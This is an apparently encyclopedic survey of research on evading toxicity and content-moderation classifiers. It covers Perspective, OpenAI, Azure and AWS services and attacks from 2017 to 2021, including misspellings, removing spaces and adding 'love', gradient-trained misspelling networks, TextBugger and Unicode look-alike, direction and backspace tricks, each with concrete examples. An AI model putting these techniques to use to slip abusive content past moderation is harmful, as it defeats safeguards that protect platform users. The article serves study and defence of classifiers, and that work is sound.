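# Evading Toxicity and Content-Moderation Classifiers

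## What moderation classifiers do and what counts as evading them

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text or images for harm so that a platform can block, flag or rank them. Social networks, comment pages, online games and dating apps use these models because people post more than human moderators could review. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) adds that manual review is slow, costly and hard to apply consistently, and exposes reviewers to harmful material. Many platforms use a classifier hosted by a company such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI, sending each item through an API and receiving scores in return.

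Evasion means changing harmful content so that the classifier passes it but people still understand it. The simplest case is a misspelt insult, and recolouring a photograph can also work. Researchers have documented the problem since 2017, when Google's subsidiary Jigsaw released Perspective, a free service for scoring comments that became the field's standard tool. That year Germany also passed its Network Enforcement Act, which required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) connect the two events in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, writing that the law moved the burden of moderation from users to platforms, which then turned to automation.

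### One comment through the pipeline

A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment abusive. *Trust and safety*, a guide to the text classifiers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example "You are so obtuse", which scores 0.92 for insult, close to 0 for profanity and threats, and 0.72 for overall toxicity. A platform treats a comment as harmful if its score is above a set threshold, so it would stop this one at a threshold of 0.7 but publish it at 0.8.

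Some sites act on the score alone. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, offers a plugin that sends each comment to Perspective, warns the writer if the score is too high, and rejects comments above a threshold, set at 0.8 by default. Larger platforms usually add human reviewers. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered system in which an automated moderator sorts posts into safe and unsafe and passes the doubtful ones to people. How many posts count as doubtful depends largely on staffing. Guidance on the site modsys suggests that a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review, while a publisher with a large team might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain.

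The companies that sell classifiers encourage this division of labour. The workflow in AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* lets a customer set confidence thresholds for flagged images and choose its own staff or outside workers as reviewers. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. These arrangements do little against evasion, however, because reviewers receive only the items that the classifier flagged or could not classify confidently, except at the publisher that reads everything. An altered insult that scores 0.05 is published immediately, and a moderator will look at it only if somebody complains.

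Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which resembles no real comment page. The scores do not match the prevalence of abuse, its severity or the agreement among annotators, so Hartmann and colleagues reject the interpretation, used in the guidance on modsys, that a score of 0.9 means nine in ten readers would call the comment toxic. OpenAI, by contrast, set out in 2024 to calibrate its scores to the probability that an item breaks the policy (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). A score of 0.7 therefore means different things on different services, and a study that applies one threshold to all of them does not compare them fairly.

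### How text and pixels become a score

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single bytes. It assigns each token a list of numbers, and a neural network then adjusts each list according to the tokens around it, so that "shot" in "a shot of espresso" ends up with different numbers from "shot" in a threat. From these the network computes one list for the whole comment. Such a list is called an embedding, and training arranges embeddings so that similar meanings lie close together. A last step turns the embedding *h* into a score, typically by the formula

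score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To compute w·h, the model multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the products. The term b is a constant, and the exponential maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The weights come from training on labelled examples. For its current model, OpenAI combined anonymised real-world data with expert annotation and synthetic examples, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The labels determine what the score can mean, and they do not always match the advertised definition. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators were looser, since either rudeness or the likely effect on the discussion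 was enough for the label. Perspective also scores each text without information about the thread, the speaker or the target.

Obfuscation changes how a word is written, through typos, symbols, spacing or look-alike characters, while keeping it readable to people. This disrupts how a model tokenizes the word. A model with a vocabulary of whole words has no entry for the altered form, and a model that uses word pieces splits it into fragments that rarely appeared with an "abusive" label in training. The embedding moves away from those of insults, and the score falls. One remedy is to drop the fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) presented a version of Perspective that processes bytes, works across languages and outperformed strong baselines on a set of tests that included human-readable obfuscation. A byte-level model has no out-of-vocabulary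 words, but a misspelling still changes the bytes it receives.

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. Successive layers of a network turn the grid into an embedding, and a final layer gives a score for each category. An NSFW classifier detects nudity, sexual content or, in some versions, other disturbing content. Many filters use embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one embedding space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". A filter can then measure how close an uploaded image lies to a description of forbidden content. Here too, the input can change a great deal while a person still sees the same content. For example, inverting the colours of a photograph alters nearly every number in the grid but leaves the outlines intact.

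### The services

Studies in this field repeatedly examine the same few products. Some are specialised classifiers trained for a fixed list of categories. Others use large foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to moderation.

Perspective is a specialised text classifier that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues list the *New York Times* and Vox Media among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service at 31 December 2026, offers customers no direct help with migration, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool as the reason. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the tests that researchers have run on Perspective.

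OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint in 2022. Since September 2024, the endpoint has run on a model based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model for text and images, and it is still free. It returns an overall "flagged" verdict and a score for each category. Some categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text, so an image submitted alone always scores 0 in them. Alecci and colleagues therefore left such categories out of their image tests, since a miss there is not evidence about robustness. OpenAI plans to keep replacing the model behind the endpoint and warns customers that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores.

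Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. It has features of both kinds of product. Microsoft describes it as a set of neural classification models with fixed categories, but the launch announcement, Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023), credits the image side to Florence, a foundation model the company trained on billions of text-image pairs. Microsoft now sells the service as Foundry Safety.

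Amazon's Comprehend service includes the English-only toxicity detector that scored "You are so obtuse". Its Rekognition service labels images and video for nudity, violence, drugs, gambling and other content, with a confidence score for each label. On 30 April 2026, AWS closed Comprehend's classifier for unsafe prompts and Rekognition's batch image moderation to new customers (AWS, 2026). Toxicity detection stays open, since AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* exempts Comprehend's other features, and AWS still sells ordinary image moderation through Rekognition.

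Google's SafeSearch, a Cloud Vision feature that is also still on sale, rates how likely an image is to fall into each of five categories, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The sample response in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* rates one image as unlikely to be adult, possibly racy and likely to be violent. Alecci and colleagues note that Amazon and Google have not disclosed enough about their image models for outsiders to tell what kind they are.

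Platforms can also use language-model moderators, which are general or specially tuned large language models asked to judge whether content breaks a policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are specially tuned examples, and anyone can download their weights. Foundation models may cover more policies and handle context better than specialised classifiers, but only tests can show whether they are harder to evade.

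### Where evasion begins and ends

An altered item evades a classifier only when its score falls on the safe side of the threshold and people can still understand the harmful content. A comment too garbled to read doesn't count, even if the classifier passes it, and neither does a photograph blurred into a grey smear. A harmful comment that passes without any alteration is an ordinary miss, or false negative. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety gives the example of "you are an idiot" with a severity of 0. Its example of a false positive, a harmless item that the classifier flags, is "you are a good person" with a severity of 4.

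The classifier's output shows whether the first condition is met. The second needs evidence about people, and studies differ in how they get it. Yang and colleagues, who used layout and emphasis to hide short harmful messages in harmless reviews, asked participants to identify the message and kept the layouts in which at least 80% of them succeeded. Alecci and colleagues used a structural similarity index, a formula that compares the original image with the altered one. When the strength of an alteration could be adjusted, they counted only versions above a chosen level of similarity. The index is practical to compute for hundreds of thousands of images, but similarity between images is only a proxy for what a viewer understands.

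Evasion overlaps with an older idea from computer vision, the imperceptible adversarial example. This is an input x + δ that the classifier labels differently from x, where the perturbation δ is smaller than some bound ε meant to keep people from noticing it. An explicit photograph altered in this way to pass a filter is a case of evasion. But evasion does not require the change to be imperceptible. Readers notice the tampering in a misspelt insult and still understand it. Attackers can therefore make much larger changes than the classical theory allows, and a defence that holds against tiny perturbations may offer no protection against large, obvious ones.

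Evading a classifier differs from jailbreaking a model. Microsoft defines a jailbreak as an attempt to manipulate an AI system through prompts that alter its rules or trick it into restricted actions. A jailbreak aims to make a model produce something, whereas evasion aims to get harmful content that already exists past a classifier. For example, when an image generator has a filter on its output, getting the generator to draw a forbidden picture is a jailbreak, and altering the finished picture so that the filter lets it through is evasion.

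An attacker's methods depend on their access to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much the score would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's output. Many hosted services return a score for every category, but sometimes the attacker can see only whether a post appeared. An attacker without the weights may also build a substitute model, use gradients to attack it, and hope the same attack works on the target. Alecci and colleagues report from earlier work that attacks transfer less well when the two models differ in architecture or training data.

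Querying a classifier through a hosted service is also easier than querying it through a platform. The same team sent roughly 600,000 queries to three companies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary user who kept resubmitting altered posts could run into rate limits, account restrictions or human review. A test of a hosted service therefore covers only one component of the pipeline.

### Two ways to count

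The evasion rate is the share of altered harmful items that pass, and researchers calculate it in two ways. Suppose that a classifier flags 80 of 100 harmful items. Someone then alters all 100, and the classifier still flags 60, all of them from the original 80. If only the items flagged beforehand count, 20 of 80 have escaped and the rate is 25%. If every harmful item counts, 40 of 100 pass and the rate is 40%. The gap comes from the 20 items that the classifier had missed from the start. With *m* for the share missed before alteration,

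rate over all items = m + (1 − m) × rate over flagged items

or, in the example, 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. The formula holds as long as no alteration turns a missed item into a flagged one.

Alecci and colleagues count only items that were flagged before alteration, to separate the effect of an alteration from disagreements between a dataset's labels and a company's policy. Yang and colleagues count all items. In their tests, Perspective flagged 61.59% of unaltered insults and 94.44% of unaltered sexual content, so an alteration with no effect would have had an evasion rate of 38% for insults and under 6% for sexual content. They report the detection rates before alteration, so readers can correct for this.

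This choice can reverse a study's conclusion. If a classifier flags 10 of 100 harmful items, and still flags 9 of those 10 after alteration, the evasion rate is 10% of the items originally flagged but 91% of all the harmful items. The lower figure measures what the alteration achieved, while the higher one measures how much of the harmful content platform users would see. The number of attempts also matters. When Yang and colleagues allow three tries per message, they count a success if any version passes, so the result can only equal or exceed the rate for a single try.

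## The first attacks on Google's Perspective, 2017 to 2019

Jigsaw opened a demonstration website for Perspective on 23 February 2017, where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. Four days later, University of Washington engineers posted a paper showing that a few typing errors could defeat Perspective, according to an announcement by the university. Over the next two years, other researchers repeated the attack on more classifiers and worked out why it succeeded.

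The figures below describe earlier versions of Perspective than the one researchers tested in 2026. Hartmann and colleagues document that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog, so scores from different dates are not comparable. Jigsaw also later adopted the byte-level model that Lees and colleagues presented in 2022.

### Nine phrases from the demonstration site

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested nine insulting phrases from examples on the Perspective website about climate change, Brexit and the US election. They altered the offending words by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside the word or spacing out its letters. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" in a comment about climate change lowered its toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. Changing "It's stupid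 and wrong" to "It's stuipd and wrong" lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.17. All nine phrases originally scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and their altered versions scored between 0.02 and 0.20.

This was a black-box attack, in which the attacker tries one change after another until the score drops. An alteration that worked in one sentence also worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered words and reuse it without further testing. But if attackers share the dictionary, Google can collect the same words and add them to its training data.

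Perspective was somewhat robust to insults with random misspellings. It gave a score of 0.34 to most misspelt or random words, which suggests that the model had a default response to words it did not know.

Hosseini and colleagues then negated the same nine phrases, and Perspective still scored them between 0.65 and 0.84. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83, almost five times as much as the misspelt insult. Every altered insult in the study scored lower than every negated phrase, so no threshold could have blocked the altered insults and allowed the negated phrases. The high scores suggest that the model was responding mainly to the presence of certain words, although some of the negated phrases are odd English and a reader might still find "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" rude.

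The nine phrases show that someone with no special access could make an insult score like a harmless comment while keeping it easy to read. They cannot give an evasion rate for abusive comments in general, because the researchers selected the phrases and do not report how many alterations failed. Seven of the nine depend on "idiot" or "stupid", so the range of insults was narrow. All nine scored high before they were altered, so the results include no abusive phrases that Perspective already missed. The researchers also relied on their own judgement that the altered phrases were readable.

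The test covered only Perspective's scores, not the moderators who might use them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes standard fact sheets for machine-learning models. Its sample sheet for Perspective describes the tool as "Not intended for fully automated moderation". The *New York Times*, for example, was planning to use Perspective for a first pass that would flag abusive comments for its staff, but an altered insult would have reached them unflagged.

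Jigsaw welcomed the study and said the tool was still in development, according to the BBC article *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that the company would probably add such examples to its training set. Hosseini and colleagues had suggested this too, though they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. They also suggested running a spell-checker first, at the risk of more false alarms, and temporarily blocking users after repeated failed attempts.

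In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) confirmed the result for the nine phrases in a larger experiment. They generated 1,000 altered versions of each of 24 toxic comments from the site. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the comments under lighter alteration and for 22 under heavier alteration.

### Seven classifiers and six alterations

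These experiments left open whether the fault lay in Perspective or in text classifiers generally. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues addressed this in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) by rebuilding seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two were character-based, using runs of one to five characters as features, and were trained on Wikipedia comments that included about 13,600 personal attacks. The other five were word-based and were trained on tweets. The seven ranged from logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from each feature, to neural networks that process words in sequence.

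The classifiers had problems even with unaltered text. When the team tested six two-class models on data from other sources, none scored above 0.51 on a measure whose maximum is 1. The same models scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on the data they were designed for. The models also tended to classify merely offensive tweets as hateful.

The researchers then wrote programs to alter the hateful messages in six ways:

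- swap two letters inside a word, leaving the first and last in place
- replace letters with similar-looking digits
- split each content word in two with a space
- remove every space from the message
- append between 10 and 50 common English words
- append between 10 and 50 words typical of the harmless messages in the training data

Only the last alteration requires some knowledge of the training data, or a good guess.

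They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful messages that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 100 hateful messages, and a classifier flags 75 of them along with 25 ordinary messages. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If it flags only 40 of the hateful messages after they are altered, along with the same 25 ordinary ones, precision falls to 0.62, recall to 0.40 and F1 to 0.48. Of the 75 hateful messages it used to catch, 35 now escape, or 47%. F1 is therefore not an evasion rate, and its recall component includes hateful messages that the classifier missed before anyone altered them. An F1 of zero is easier to interpret because it means the classifier caught no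 hateful messages.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered examples that keep their original labels. The first row of the table below gives F1 for unaltered messages. Each cell in the later rows gives F1 after the alteration, first without adversarial training and then with it.

| Alteration | Character-based logistic regression, Wikipedia | Character-based neural network, Wikipedia | Word-based convolutional-recurrent network, hateful tweets against all others | Same design, racist and sexist tweets | Same design, tweets about refugees and Muslims | Word-based recurrent network, racist and sexist tweets | Word-based logistic regression, tweets in three classes |
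|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Typos | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.42 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.08 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
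| Spaces removed | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Common words appended | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.18 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| Harmless-class words appended | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.14 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.30 |

Every classifier lost accuracy under most of the alterations, so the weakness was not limited to Perspective. Adversarial training recovered much of the loss. It worked especially well against digit substitutions, because the program always made the same ones and the classifier could learn them as new spellings. Typos were harder to learn because they varied at random. A spell-checker helped about as much as adversarial training for some models and much less for others.

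Adversarial training against added spaces brought the word-based models back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their original F1, although the researchers had expected it to do little. A five-letter word can be split in four places, so a sentence of ten such words has over a million split versions, far too many to include in training. The models probably recovered because the number of fragments grows much more slowly than the number of sentences. The four splits of a five-letter word produce only eight fragments for the model to learn.

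In all these tests, the same program altered the training examples and the test messages. The recovered scores therefore measure protection against an attack the defender already knows, and an attacker can use a different one.

### What happens when the spaces disappear

Removing spaces reduced the F1 scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.00 or 0.01. These models split text at the spaces and look up each word in a fixed vocabulary. "They are idiots" gives three known words, but "Theyareidiots" gives one string that is not in the vocabulary. The models replace any such string with a single placeholder for unknown words, so every message without spaces becomes the same input and gets the same label. In these five models, that label was almost always "not hateful".

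Another result in the study supports this explanation. The network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims correctly classified 89% of offensive tweets as not hateful, which had seemed unusually good. But its vocabulary was so small that the placeholder replaced more than 40% of the words in an average tweet, and the network associated the placeholder with harmless text.

A character-based classifier needs no word list, so it can still use "idiot" and its shorter pieces as evidence in "Theyareidiots". It does lose the character sequences that include a space, which mark where words begin or end. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that this loss explains the drop from 0.75 to about 0.55. When they removed the spaces from both the training data and the test messages, the character-based models scored between 0.72 and 0.74. They recommended character-based models for this reason.

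Adversarial training could not protect the word-based models from this attack. It added each joined-up comment to the vocabulary as one long word, which would help only if someone posted exactly the same comment again.

### Why harmless additions should not cancel harm

Appending harmless words worsened the performance of both character-based and word-based models, even though the insult itself stayed intact. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between hate speech and the way classifiers make decisions. A message that contains a hateful sentence is hateful, and adding ordinary words doesn't necessarily change that. Classifiers, however, base their output on the whole text, so the result depends on how much of it is hateful and how much is ordinary.

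A simple example is a classifier that gives each word a score, positive for abusive and negative for harmless, and averages the scores. Five words whose scores sum to 6 have an average of 1.2. Adding ten friendly words at −0.2 each lowers the total to 4 and raises the number of words to 15, so the average drops to 0.27. If the classifier converts these averages with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−average), its output falls from 0.77 to 0.57, which puts the message below a threshold of 0.7 with the insult unchanged. Most of the drop comes from dilution, since ten neutral words with a score of 0 would lower the average to 0.4.

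Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but the same explanation fits one exception in the experiment. Appending common words lowered the three-class logistic regression's F1 only from 0.50 to 0.48. Its main alternative to "hateful" was "offensive", and ordinary English words are not evidence that a tweet is offensive, so the padding did not push messages strongly towards another class.

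Researchers had described the same trick against spam filters by 2005. Gröndahl and colleagues proposed countering it by training with padded examples, treating hate speech as an anomaly within ordinary text, and returning to keyword methods that detect a hateful term regardless of the surrounding text.

The argument covers only additions unrelated to the insult, because other additions change what a message means. The word "not" can turn an insult into a denial, and a writer may quote abuse to condemn it. A detector that responded only to the worst word would flag both, just as Perspective flagged the negated phrases in 2017. Gröndahl and colleagues found related false alarms when they added a common curse word to friendly sentences. "I love you" scored 0.02 on Perspective without the curse and 0.77 with it. A classifier therefore has to ignore irrelevant words while taking account of those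 that bear on the insult, which a list of keywords cannot do.

### Perspective a year later

Gröndahl and colleagues also entered the altered versions of the nine 2017 phrases into Perspective and got much higher scores than in 2017. They then tried their own attack, removing all the spaces from the original phrases and adding the word "love". HIIT's announcement of the study, *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, gives the mild example "Ihateyou love". The added word was meant to shift the classification toward non-toxic when a model had little evidence either way about an unknown string.

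| Alteration from 2017 | Original, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Altered, 2018 | Joined with "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
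| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Perspective had improved on these phrases. The three with misspelt insults now scored at least 0.82, but the five with dots inside the insults scored between 0.38 and 0.79. A comment page with a threshold of 0.8 would still have published six of the nine altered phrases.

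The reason for the improvement is uncertain. The toxicity model had gone from version 1 to version 5 by late 2018, according to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, and Jigsaw may have made it better at handling misspellings in general. But the nine phrases had been public since February 2017, so the company could have trained on them directly, as Burnap expected. Retesting the same phrases cannot distinguish between these explanations.

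The "love" attack brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the upper limit of the range that Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of them scored either 0.35 or 0.37 despite containing different insults. These scores are close to the 0.34 that Hosseini and colleagues had recorded for random words, which suggests that Perspective still gave a default score to unrecognised strings. Jigsaw could have raised such a default above the threshold, but Perspective would then have flagged comments with unusual names, hashtags or foreign words.

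The same attack reduced the scores of the word-based models among the seven research classifiers to 0.00 or 0.01. The character-based models scored 0.52 and 0.55, about the same as when the team removed the spaces without adding "love".

Gröndahl and colleagues do not report how the nine phrases scored on Perspective with the spaces removed and no "love". Kahu and Ahuja (2025) offer some evidence in *All You Need is "Leet"*, a student project whose references date it to about 2019. Removing the spaces from 20,705 tweets moved 79.8% of them out of Perspective's upper band, which Kahu and Ahuja set at 0.66 and above. Swapping letters in the worst words moved only 31.2%. These percentages include tweets that fell only to the middle band, where many platforms would still want human review. They are also percentages of all the tweets, including those that were never in the upper band, so the share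 of initially toxic tweets that escaped was somewhat higher. The only evidence on readability is the opinion of classmates who saw some examples.

### A network that learned to misspell

All these attacks used fixed recipes or human trial and error. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, used machine learning to choose the misspellings. They started from HotFlip, a white-box attack that calculates which single character to change in order to mislead a classifier most. HotFlip represents each position in a sentence by a list of numbers, one for each possible character, with a 1 for the character that is there and 0 for the rest. If *L* is the classifier's error, replacing character *a* with *b* at position *i* changes the error by approximately

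∂L/∂x(i,b) − ∂L/∂x(i,a)

HotFlip computes this for every position and every replacement, then uses the largest values to choose a change. It repeats the process until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The calculation requires the model's gradients, which Perspective's users did not have.

The researchers therefore trained a substitute classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had published with toxicity labels. They ran HotFlip against the substitute on 13,815 toxic sentences and recorded every change. They then trained a second network on these records to predict which character HotFlip would change and what the replacement would be. This network needed no gradients and ran 19 to 39 times faster than versions of HotFlip that achieved similar results.

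The trained attacker changed an average of five characters per sentence to defeat the substitute model, compared with 56 for random changes. This helps explain why Perspective had seemed fairly robust to random misspellings in 2017 even though a few deliberate ones defeated it.

Gil and colleagues then chose 136 toxic sentences at random, altered each until it fooled the substitute, and submitted the results to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67. In one sentence, "sucks" became "xuxks" and the score dropped from 0.93 to 0.22. Perspective misclassified 42% of the altered sentences, meaning that their scores fell from above 0.7, the toxic range, to something lower. This figure includes both sentences that fell below 0.3, which the researchers classed as non-toxic, and sentences in the uncertain range between 0.3 and 0.7. A platform that sent uncertain comments to moderators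 could still have caught some of them.

Unlike Hosseini and colleagues, this team tested whether people still recognised the abuse. Five annotators judged 150 sentences, and nobody saw both versions of the same sentence. They labelled 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences as toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a different version of the attacker than the one used on Perspective. It needed more changes per sentence on the substitute (8.6 against 5.05), so its sentences were probably no easier to read than those sent to Perspective.

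The attack also weakens one of the defences proposed in 2017, blocking users after repeated failures, which depends on attackers experimenting on the service itself. Gil and colleagues experimented on the substitute and sent Perspective only the finished sentences.

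## Laboratory experiments on text classifiers

When Perspective's scores for the nine altered phrases rose between 2017 and 2018, nobody outside Jigsaw could tell why. Researchers who train their own classifiers avoid this problem because they know the training texts and the vocabulary, can query the classifier as often as they like, and can change one part while keeping the rest fixed. But their results may hold only for the classifier they built, and several of the best-known experiments used film reviews, news or spam instead of abuse.

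In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) present DeepWordBug, a program that misspells the words a classifier relies on most. To test whether a larger vocabulary would help a classifier resist the attack, they trained four versions of a word-based classifier with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words. The attack worked about equally well on all four.

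They also found that 70% of the occurrences of the "unknown word" placeholder in a spam filter's training data were in spam, so a misspelling made a message look more like spam. Gröndahl and colleagues' classifier for tweets about refugees, by contrast, had learned to treat unknown words as harmless. Whether a misspelling helps an attacker therefore depends partly on where unknown words happened to appear in the training data, which the user of a hosted service cannot inspect.

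### Misspelling the words that matter

An attacker without gradients can still find the important words by deleting them one at a time. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) define the importance of word *j* in a text of *m* words as

C(j) = F(w₁, …, wₘ) − F(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ)

where F is the classifier's score for the class it originally chose. Suppose that a classifier gives "Your plan is foolish and lazy" a toxicity score of 0.86. The ranking might look like this:

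| Word deleted | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| foolish | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| lazy | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Your | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| is | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| and | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| plan | 0.88 | −0.02 |

This takes seven queries, one for the whole comment and one for each deletion. TextBugger, the program the paper is named after, then tries several alterations of the top word. For "foolish", Li and colleagues list "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and the synonym "silly". The program keeps whichever version lowers the score most. If the classifier still labels the comment toxic, the program moves on to "lazy". It stops if a similarity formula indicates that the text has changed too much. In longer texts, it scores each sentence separately and starts with the highest-scoring one.

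The method can misjudge comments with several insults. If two insults are equally strong, deleting either one may leave the score high because the other remains, so both rank low.

DeepWordBug can also score a word by replacing it with the "unknown word" placeholder instead of deleting it. For a word-based classifier, this measures exactly what a misspelling will do, because the classifier replaces any misspelt word with that placeholder. This is also why Gao and colleagues found little difference between swapping, replacing, deleting and inserting letters.

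Choosing the right words mattered much more. Across eight datasets, DeepWordBug's best scoring method cut the accuracy of a word-based recurrent network by 68% on average, while misspelling random words cut it by only 7%. Choosing words by their gradients cut it by only 16%, even though that method requires white-box access. This may be because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a whole word is a large one. On a character-based network, the placeholder score worked best and cut accuracy by almost half. Gröndahl and colleagues had recommended character-based models as safer, but their alterations did not target the most important words.

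However, the experiment allowed up to 30 edits per text, and the news items averaged only 41 words. One altered email in the paper begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an" and continues in the same way. Gao and colleagues believed that most readers would understand their examples, and cited psychological research in which swapped letters slowed reading by about 11%. They did not test their own texts on readers, and their experiments did not include abusive comments.

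Li and colleagues trained three classifiers on Wikipedia comments from a public competition on toxicity, then attacked them using TextBugger with full access to the models. The attack succeeded on 92.3% of comments against logistic regression, 82.5% against a convolutional network and 94.8% against a recurrent network, changing about one word in ten. Changing random words succeeded at most 1.4% of the time.

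TextBugger succeeded against the 2018 version of Perspective 60.1% of the time and DeepWordBug 33.5%, both without access to its internals. The paper is unclear about whether these rates include comments that the classifier got wrong before alteration, but this makes little difference for Perspective, which classified 98.7% of the unaltered comments correctly. Comments altered only to fool the team's own logistic regression model also fooled Perspective 38.1% of the time.

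To check that people still understood the texts, Li and colleagues showed original and altered film reviews and comments to 297 crowd workers. The workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, against 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They noticed 30% of the planted errors and 38% of the errors already there. This is good evidence that the alterations did little damage, though the paper combines the results for reviews and comments. Labels also can't capture every change in meaning, since readers would still call a text toxic if an alteration turned a threat into an insult.

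### Strings that look the same and are not

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) avoided the visible trace that a misspelling leaves by changing how a computer stores the text but not how it looks on screen.

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. The Latin letter "o" is number 111 and the Cyrillic letter "о" is number 1086, but most fonts draw them alike. A classifier's tokenizer compares the numbers, not the shapes, with a vocabulary, so "fool" with one Cyrillic letter doesn't match the entry for "fool". Byte-level models also receive different input, because the usual encoding stores the Latin letter as one byte and the Cyrillic letter as two.

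Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of change:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen, but they can break a word into unfamiliar fragments.
- Look-alike letters from other alphabets turn a common word into a rare or unknown one.
- Direction controls, which exist so that people can mix English with Hebrew or Arabic, make the screen show letters in a different order from the stored one. The classifier reads the stored order.
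- Deletion controls, such as backspace, make the screen erase a character that the classifier still receives.

In one example, a classifier gave "You are a coward and a fool." a toxicity score of 96.8%. After the researchers inserted five extra letters, each followed by a backspace, the score fell to 8.2%.

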